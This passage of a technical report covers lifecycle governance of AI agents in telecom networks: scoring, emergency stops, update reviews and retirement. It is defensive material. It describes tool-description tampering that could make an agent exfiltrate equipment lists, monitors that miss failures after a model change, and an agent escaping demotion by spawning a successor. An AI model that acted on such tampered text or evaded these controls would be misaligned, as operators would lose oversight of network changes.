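$$\text{Score} = \frac{59 + 30 + 15}{59 + 200 + 30 + 15} = \frac{104}{304} = 34\%$$

The decision changes from promotion to demotion. This is right because the success rate doesn't reflect how many sites each failure takes down. If engineers made the same 180 changes and failed five times, at one site each time, their success rate would be 97.2%, lower than the agent's 99.4%, but the agent would have taken down 40 times as many sites.

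Weighting by impact can also mislead, because four harmless changes to a label on 1,000 sites would lift the agent's score from 34% to 95%. Adding a rule that no average can override is safer. *AgentAudit* (2026) does this by capping an agent's overall score at 30 out of 100 if it fails badly on security, on the faithful use of tool results or on the integrity of its actions. A network operator could decide that any failure affecting more than 20 sites blocks promotion and lowers the agent's tier. That restriction should end when engineers have found the cause and tested a remedy. In the example, the outage would drop out of the score after three months, whether or not anyone had fixed the problem.

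### Rare emergencies

A good record on routine work is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a rare emergency. The repair agent could restart 10,000 sites without facing a regional power failure. If it had handled three such failures well, the cautious score above would be only 44%, and a perfect raw score would have decayed to 0.51 after six months without another failure. A score of this kind can rarely justify authority in emergencies.

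One option is to keep separate records of an agent's routine and emergency work. This prevents the worst mistake, which is to grant emergency authority based on routine success, but it leaves the agent with no way to qualify for emergency work. Operators can produce some of the missing evidence by running drills on a digital twin, though drills test only the problems that someone anticipated.

Another response is to make an agent's authority depend on conditions. Shajari argues that evidence supports an agent's authority only while the circumstances resemble those in which the evidence arose. In a market crash, a trading agent might have to accept lower limits, wait for approval or only make recommendations, even if the agent itself had not changed. If applied strictly to networks, this rule would have switched off T-Mobile's antenna adjustments during the winter storm, when customers needed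 them most. An operator can avoid that by testing a few emergency measures in advance and leaving only those available when conditions change.

Few engineers have seen many regional power failures, so a fair test would compare the agent with the engineers actually on duty. The comparison has to include the size of the errors, because an agent can repeat one mistake at hundreds of sites before anyone notices.

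An agent's good record can make an emergency more dangerous because it can lead a supervisor to check the agent less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which more capable models checked a proven partner's work roughly 60% to 85% less often when they remembered its record. A supervisory agent that behaved this way would check a reliable radio agent least when that agent met its first unfamiliar fault. The operator should set a minimum amount of checking that applies regardless of an agent's record.

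On balance, the objection is a good reason not to give an agent general freedom in emergencies just because it has done routine work well. It is a much weaker argument against allowing the agent a short list of measures that engineers have tested and limited beforehand.

### Quarantine, emergency stop and what takes over

Quarantine isolates a suspicious agent without destroying the evidence. The agent loses access to live equipment and other agents, and its recorded state becomes "suspended". Engineers can keep a copy running on recorded data to see what it would do next. This is especially useful after an attack, since the malicious instruction may still be in the agent's memory.

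An emergency stop ends the agent's work altogether. The NGMN Alliance requires an orderly shutdown that protects the network and keeps the logs. A person can trigger the stop, or software can do so when a red line for performance, security breaches or runaway behaviour is crossed. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* emphasises speed more, calling for an automated switch that immediately revokes the agent's permissions and halts its operations.

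Both aims fit into one sequence:

1. The registry marks the agent as suspended, so it receives no new tasks.
2. The authorisation service cancels its credentials and every grant it has passed on.
3. Separate recovery software, with its own identity, completes or reverses any unfinished change.
4. The platform saves the logs, memory and exact versions of the components.
5. The dispatcher hands open tasks to whatever replaces the agent.

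The last step needs the most preparation. For routine work, the older automation is the natural replacement. *6G* (2026) argues that, for routine actions, operators must retain deterministic controls, meaning software that always responds to the same input in the same way. These controls can keep a cell running safely, though less efficiently.

The agent could also be limited to an advisory role, as with Microsoft's system after a general rise in failures. This makes sense if the agent diagnoses faults well but repairs them badly. If someone has tampered with the agent, its advice is unsafe too. Restoring the previous version helps only if the latest update caused the problem.

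Engineers have to handle the rest, and there may not be enough of them. If agents normally resolve 95% of tickets, stopping all the agents would multiply the engineers' workload by 20. The operator should therefore decide in advance which tickets can wait, and rehearse the handover while the agents are working normally.

Other agents may depend on the one that stopped. In the simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, one agent's failure automatically blocked the six that relied on it, directly or indirectly, while the other ten continued. Blocking them prevents bad information from spreading, but in a network it could also disable the repair agents during a fault. Each repair agent therefore needs another source of data or a simpler way to work without the failed agent.

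### Which updates need a new review

An update raises the question of whether the evidence about the old agent still applies to the new one. Sun and colleagues want every change to be identifiable, verifiable and traceable, but they do not specify which tests each kind needs. A reasonable set of triggers would be:

| Change | Renewed testing |
|---|---|
| Model | all gates again, from offline tests to canary deployment |
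| Prompt | full offline and sandbox tests, plus a canary if the agent can change the network |
| Knowledge, routine refresh | automatic checks of age, format and a sample of entries |
| Knowledge, new source | offline tests, and sandbox tests with planted instructions |
| Memory | regular tests on a copy, and full offline tests after a large import or deletion |
| Tool, including its description | sandbox tests of every task that uses it, and new approval if it can do more than before |
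| Permission, wider | the same review as a promotion |
| Permission, narrower | immediate effect, then a test that the agent stops cleanly at the new limit |

A new model needs the most testing because it can change every judgement the agent makes. Average scores hide many of these changes. Suppose the old model solves 900 of 1,000 test cases and the new one solves 920. The new model may have gained 80 cases and lost 60, and those 60 could include every case involving a power failure. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates and found no single signal that predicts which cases a new model will lose, so engineers have to compare the results case by case.

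*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that, when judging search results, Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgments that Qwen 2.5 had got right. Reverting to an older model can also introduce errors. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct answers. These are older models and a different task, but the results show why a newer version still needs to be tested.

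The monitor needs testing too. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that a monitor tuned to one model scored only 0.527 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recalibration raised the score to 0.885. An operator that replaces the model without recalibrating the monitor may not be warned when the new model fails.

Sometimes the supplier changes the model without asking the operator. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that regularly queries the supplier's system for the model version and withdraws the agent's approval when it changes. If many agents share a model, one update could suspend them all. The operator should negotiate a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and use the daily tests to catch changes that don't alter the version number.

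Prompts need the same version control as software, even though they look like harmless text and an engineer can edit one in seconds. An operator cannot repeat every test each time an agent's knowledge changes, such as when the network map updates overnight. Routine knowledge updates can instead pass through automatic checks, provided that a new source or format triggers a proper review.

A change to a tool's description can change an agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same, because the language model reads the description to decide when to use the tool. Suppose a restart tool accepts the name of any core function, but its description reads "restarts functions in the test laboratory", so the agent uses it only there. If the supplier changes the text to "restarts any core function", the agent may start using the tool on the live network, which its credential already allowed.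 The new text could also contain an instruction that affects other tools, such as "send the equipment list to this address first".

*ETDI* (2025) describes how a supplier or an attacker can alter a tool in this way after a customer has approved it, without triggering a new request for approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, lists the same attack. *ETDI* proposes signed, versioned descriptions, which make any change visible. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for mature agents, includes fixed versions of outside tools, automatic tests on every change and documented releases. Narrow credentials are still the stronger protection, because they limit the damage even if the agent acts on a false description.

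After an update, someone also has to decide how to treat the agent's record. The agent keeps its identity for life, but Shajari argues that identity alone should not entitle it to keep its authority after a change. An operator can therefore store each result with the version that produced it. After a change of model, the new version would start under supervision and regain the agent's old authority once its own results justified it.

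### Agents that learn and agents that create agents

An agent that learns in service can change without anyone releasing an update. It might store a lesson from a repair, rewrite part of its prompt or add a procedure. Its certification may then no longer be valid. The NGMN Alliance reports that the industry is still debating whether agents should modify themselves in live networks.

The safest arrangement separates learning from acting. The agent writes its lessons to a queue, engineers test them, and the next version includes those that pass. A lesson from the first hour of a storm may therefore not reach the agent until the storm has ended. A compromise is to let the agent remember facts for the current task, such as which sites have lost power, but to hold new rules, such as "ignore this alarm", for testing.

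Small changes also add up. If each of 20 weekly updates alters 1% of an agent's decisions, each comparison with the previous week shows only a small change, but by the end up to a fifth of the agent's decisions may differ from those of the certified version. The operator should always compare the agent with the certified version and let the certificate lapse when the difference reaches a set limit.

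The NGMN Alliance expects Level 5 agents to program themselves and create specialised agents for unforeseen problems. It adds that operators may still want to state limits for such a system. A temporary process that fills an existing role can share that role's record, but a new kind of agent needs its own owner, purpose, limits and tests. People could not review every new kind if agents created dozens in an hour.

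Engineers could instead approve templates in advance. A template might allow diagnosis agents that have read-only tools and expire after one hour, while any agent that fits no template would need a person's approval. An agent that creates others should not write their tests, since it would probably miss the same problems in testing that it missed when creating them. Limits on the number of changes should apply to the creator and all its agents together, or an agent allowed 10 changes an hour could create 50 others that make 500. New agents should also inherit their creator's record of failures but not its record of successes. Otherwise, a demoted agent could regain its authority by creating a successor with a clean record.

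## Retirement: withdrawing an agent safely

Retirement permanently removes an agent from service. Another agent, older software or an engineer takes over any work that still matters, the agent permanently loses its access, and the operator keeps the record of what it did.

Retiring an agent takes more than stopping, suspending, replacing or deleting it. A stopped or suspended agent may return to work. Replacing an agent moves its work to a successor, but the old agent may still have its credentials. Deleting an agent removes software or data, which can destroy evidence and leave the agent's credentials active.

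*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent without valid credentials may still be registered, and that other systems may still trust it. The paper therefore recommends that operators end the agent's identity in their central identity service and notify every other domain that accepts that identity. Operators can still keep the agent's record, as long as no system accepts the old identifier as a login and no new agent ever receives it.

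### Reasons to retire an agent

The usual reasons for retiring an agent are a replacement, the end of the service it supported, long inactivity, a failed review, excessive cost, or a supplier ending support for the model. Some of these reasons call for more caution than others.

Inactivity alone is a weak reason to retire an agent. In the optical-network proposal by Zhang and colleagues, the agent that takes fibre links out of service is idle between jobs. A rule that retired every agent after 90 idle days would remove it even though it was working as designed. Long inactivity should prompt a review in which the owner names the event that would bring the agent back into use. An agent that fails the review should first be suspended, then retired if nobody can repair it or the repair isn't worth the effort.

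When agents share a model, an agent's share of the bill can overstate what retiring it would save. Suppose four agents split a €40,000 monthly hosting bill equally. Retiring one may save almost nothing and raise the others' share from €10,000 to about €13,300 each, which makes the next agent look too expensive as well. The review should count only the costs that retiring the agent would remove.

When a supplier withdraws a model, the operator doesn't choose the date. Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating* gives the example of OpenAI forcing a move from its GPT-4 models to GPT-5, after which a prompt that had long worked might fail. The operator then has to retire the agent or test it with a new model.

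Organisations often keep using software after support ends. The Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems 2025* (2025) examined 57 systems in the Australian state's government departments and found half of them in use beyond their expected lifespan. Old software on an operator's own machines can keep running without security fixes. But an agent that calls a supplier's remote model stops working when the supplier switches the model off, so the handover has to be complete by then.

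### A safe order

In their draft, Sun and colleagues list six parts of retirement: cancelling the identity, revoking permissions, disconnecting tools, clearing knowledge and memory, ending ties with other agents, and archiving operating data. They do not argue for an order, but an operator who worked through the list from top to bottom would remove the agent's access before anyone had taken over its tasks, and clear its memory before archiving its data.

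A safer order puts the steps that the operator can reverse first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice for any kind of asset, according to the blog post *Agent Decommissioning*: replacements should be working before anyone does something irreversible. For a planned retirement, the order could be:

1. The owner lists everything that depends on the agent, and the registry stops offering it for new work. AWS calls an agent at this point "deprecated".
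2. A successor takes over the unfinished tasks, the standing goals and the settings the agent has left in the network.
3. The operator archives the logs, the memory and the exact versions of the components, and checks that the archive is readable.
4. The operator suspends the agent, cancels its credentials and the grants it has passed on, and accounts for requests already on their way.
5. Engineers watch for problems, and reinstate the agent if something essential fails.
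6. The owner and network operations approve the retirement. The operator then cancels the identity in every domain, disconnects the tools and ends the agent's ties with other agents.
7. The operator clears the remaining memory and knowledge, except for anything other agents still need, and records the deletion.

If an attacker may control the agent, suspension has to come first, even if some tasks fail as a result.

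Standing goals are easy to lose in step 2. An instruction such as "keep dropped calls below 0.5%" has no end date and may not appear in any list of open tickets. The owner has to look for such goals in the agent's prompt, memory and policies as well as its queue.

Step 4 is harder than it looks because queued requests can still take effect after revocation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which the controller cancels a task, revokes its credential and sees the process end, but a message already in a queue still causes a change. They would first stop issuing new authority, then make every system that could still carry out a change reject the old authority, a block they call a fence. Next, the operator accounts for every request in transit and verifies the result. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and the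 operator cannot treat it as a success just because time has passed.

In the small test suite, the three runs without a fence accepted a late change, while the four with a fence rejected it, one of them after a restart. The tests used no real service providers, so they support the method's logic more than its practicality. It may not be possible to install such a fence on an old router.

Engineers also have to find out what happened to requests sent just before the suspension. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking a grant blocks another attempt but does not show whether the original request succeeded. For a network agent, engineers can check this by comparing the log with the equipment's current configuration.

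The retirement sequence needs to include sub-agents. *L3M* (2026), a research prototype for running agents, retires the deepest sub-agents first and works upwards, so that no sub-agent is left working for a parent that has already been retired. It removes an agent's authority at retirement and its memory in a separate, later step.

No operator appears to have published a trial of retiring an AI agent from a live network. The closest tested practice is in *MANATEE* (2026), which describes a platform that replaces a poorly performing radio application (xApp) with an earlier, stable version, checking it on a simulated, an emulated and then a real base station. The automated work took about 5.6 seconds per station, or 16.8 seconds in total. The xApp only monitored performance, so its replacement had no half-finished changes or standing goals to take over. Handing over an agent's work, which can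 include both, may take weeks.

### A radio agent that leaves 400 cells behind

Suppose an agent has tuned 400 cells for three years and a new agent is about to replace it. In 340 cells, the old agent has made lasting changes to antenna tilt and power. In the other 60, it lowers the power at midnight to save energy and restores it at 5 a.m. A supervisory agent sends the old agent coverage complaints from all 400 cells.

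If someone revokes the agent's credentials at one in the morning, the 60 cells stay on low power, because nothing in the base stations marks that setting as temporary. Calls begin to drop when commuters arrive. Meanwhile, the supervisory agent keeps sending complaints to an agent that can no longer act. If it treats each refusal as a temporary fault, it may retry for hours before anyone notices.

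Revoking the old agent's credentials too late causes different problems. For example, the new agent may start on Monday while the old one keeps its access until the end of the month and still receives tasks from the supervisory agent. The old agent raises a cell's power to fix a coverage complaint, the new one lowers it to reduce interference, and the cycle repeats. Each agent stays within its own hourly limit, but together they make twice as many changes as the operator meant to allow. If the team has already switched off the old agent's monitoring, engineers may see only that the cell's power keeps changing.

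The operator can avoid both problems by letting only one agent write to a cell at a time. It first redirects new tasks from the old supervisory agent to its successor. The old agent finishes or returns its open tasks and, at five, restores normal power in the 60 cells. The operator then revokes the old agent's write access to the cells in batches and gives the successor access to each batch a few minutes later. The gap does little harm because the cells keep their last settings.

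The 340 lasting settings still need an owner. Resetting them all to their values from three years ago would be a large and risky change, because the neighbouring cells have changed too. Leaving them alone is safer at first, but some will become wrong. For example, if the agent tilted an antenna by two degrees because a construction crane blocked the signal, nobody will know to reverse the tilt when the crane is gone.

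The handover should list each setting's current and previous values, the date and reason for the change, and any condition that should trigger a review. The new agent can then reassess the cells in small batches, as in a canary deployment. If the old agent never logged its reasons, engineers will have to reconstruct them from tickets and measurements, starting with the cells whose settings differ most from their neighbours'.

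### Keeping the records and clearing the memory

The operator should usually delete most of the memory a retired agent used to do its work, since it may contain customer data or an attacker's instructions. The operator must keep the log, however, so that people can find out what the agent did. A year after the radio agent retires, its log may be the only record that explains a strange setting.

Official guidance can blur this distinction. The Australian Government's *Decommission*, part of its technical standard for AI, tells agencies to decommission an agent's memory and to remove or repurpose the "tools, logs, and resources" unique to it. A team that followed this literally could delete the audit trail. The model by Surapani and colleagues is the better guide because it keeps a retired agent's record. The operator should keep the log for at least as long as customers or regulators can ask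 about the agent's work.

An agent's memory is difficult to clear because information in it may have been copied elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists places where unsafe information can survive, including summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, cached plans and files shared with other agents. If the radio agent once told a core agent to ignore a certain alarm, the core agent could still follow that advice after the radio agent's memory was cleared. The survey recommends isolating the affected material and tracing its origins before deleting anything, so that the clean-up does not destroy evidence.

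A retired agent's mistakes can also be mistaken for facts. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how organisations store an AI system's outputs in their records and continue to rely on them after withdrawing the system. In a network, a retired agent's wrong diagnoses may remain in closed tickets that its successor uses as knowledge. Each ticket should therefore name the agent and version that made the diagnosis, so engineers can find the retired agent's diagnoses and exclude any that nobody confirmed.

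Responsibility for an agent's past decisions remains after it is retired. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019, during a period in which the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. According to Frimpong, government reports in 2021 indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The algorithm was only one part of the scandal, but the case is a good reason to name someone to handle complaints after an agent is retired.

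### Forgotten accounts

Sun and colleagues warn that retiring an agent poorly leaves its identities, permissions and data behind. Official audits make this risk credible, although they cover ordinary government accounts rather than AI agents in networks.

Auditors found that public bodies in Queensland had processes for removing unused accounts but had not tested whether they worked. They also found that system accounts, which belong to software rather than people, had weak passwords and more access than they needed. Problems with the security of these accounts made up 8.5% of the weaknesses in IT controls.

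A US audit found a more serious case at Customs and Border Protection, where all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users could use one highly privileged service account, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. This account was overexposed rather than abandoned, but the agency also had trouble identifying which of its accounts were privileged, and it cannot reliably retire privileged accounts without identifying them first.

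Employees' accounts should be easier to close, since a departure normally goes through human resources, whereas an agent has no end date unless someone sets one. Even so, Jamison (2026) reports in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* that CBP had failed to promptly disable 20% of a sample of employees' accounts.

Evidence on ownership is weaker. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites IBM researchers' finding that identity management teams are typically responsible for only 44% of an organisation's machine identities. The paper treats the rest as essentially ungoverned, but other teams may look after some of them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that dormant AI agents retain credentials and system access. This is the most direct evidence about agents, but it comes from a security company's report.

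None of these figures shows how many abandoned agents telecom networks contain. An operator can count its own at the quarterly reviews AWS recommends by comparing its registry with the accounts on controllers and equipment. Any account that matches no active agent, person or known program needs to be given an owner or removed. Engineers should also try to log in with the credentials of recently retired agents, since the Queensland audit shows that an organization can have a removal process that nobody has checked.

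### When no engineer knows the agent's work

After several years, an agent may be doing jobs that no engineer remembers how to do or even knows exist. Accounting offers a close parallel. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company that had used specialised software for over a decade to calculate the depreciation of its fixed assets. In 2015, the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people.

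The accountants could not specify what the new system needed because they did not know everything the old one did. The company declined one function as a "luxury feature". Months later, the balance sheet did not add up, and they discovered that this function had allocated depreciation differences, a necessary task that nobody had performed since. The study covers one company, and only three of the people interviewed had worked with both systems, but it documents a failure that an operator could easily repeat.

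Before an agent is retired, it is better to run shadow mode in reverse than to ask engineers whether they could manage without the agent. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) finds that workers and managers may both fail to notice a loss of skill while the automation still works. In reversed shadow mode, engineers or the successor do the work while software records what the old agent would have done. Each disagreement may reveal a forgotten duty. A month-long test would miss an annual task, so someone should also go through at least a year of logs and list every kind of action the agent took.

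The accountants recovered partly by copying the old software's report form into a spreadsheet and comparing their calculations with past results, which they could still view in the old program. They also wrote manuals, took courses and bought advice from the software's supplier. For a network agent, the equivalents are a read-only archive and a support contract that lasts beyond the retirement date.

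If the engineers still cannot do the work, the operator should postpone retirement and keep the agent under closer supervision while they learn. The operator cannot do this if the supplier is about to withdraw the model, so engineers need to practise the agent's essential tasks for as long as it is in service.

### When only one of several agents retires

Several agents can use the same language model with different prompts, memories and permissions, so retiring one should leave the model running. If the agents share one key to the model, cancelling the key stops them all, but keeping it lets any forgotten copy of the retired agent go on using the model. Each agent therefore needs its own key from the day it registers.

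Shared helper agents are harder to handle. Suppose a map agent answers questions for both a radio diagnosis agent, which is retiring, and a capacity agent, which is not. Revoking everything below the diagnosis agent would also cut off the map agent and leave the capacity agent without data. *VERA* (2026) proposes a more precise rule. Let $G$ be the network of delegations and $e$ the delegation that the operator withdraws. The agents that should lose their authority are

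$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

These are the agents that had a valid chain of authority before the withdrawal but have none without $e$. The map agent keeps its authority because the capacity agent's chain still reaches it. A sub-agent that served only the diagnosis agent loses its authority.

The map agent may still have work in its queue from the retired agent. Zhu and Wang would let this work continue only if the remaining authority is sufficient for it and the system explicitly transfers the work to that authority. Otherwise, the map agent would still be acting on the retired agent's permissions.

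If engineers have trained the shared model on the retired agent's tickets, clearing that agent's memory does not remove what the model learned from them. This may be harmless if the tickets contain only radio measurements. If they contain personal data that has to be erased, the operator may need to retrain or replace the model, and then put every remaining agent that uses it through the tests for a new model.
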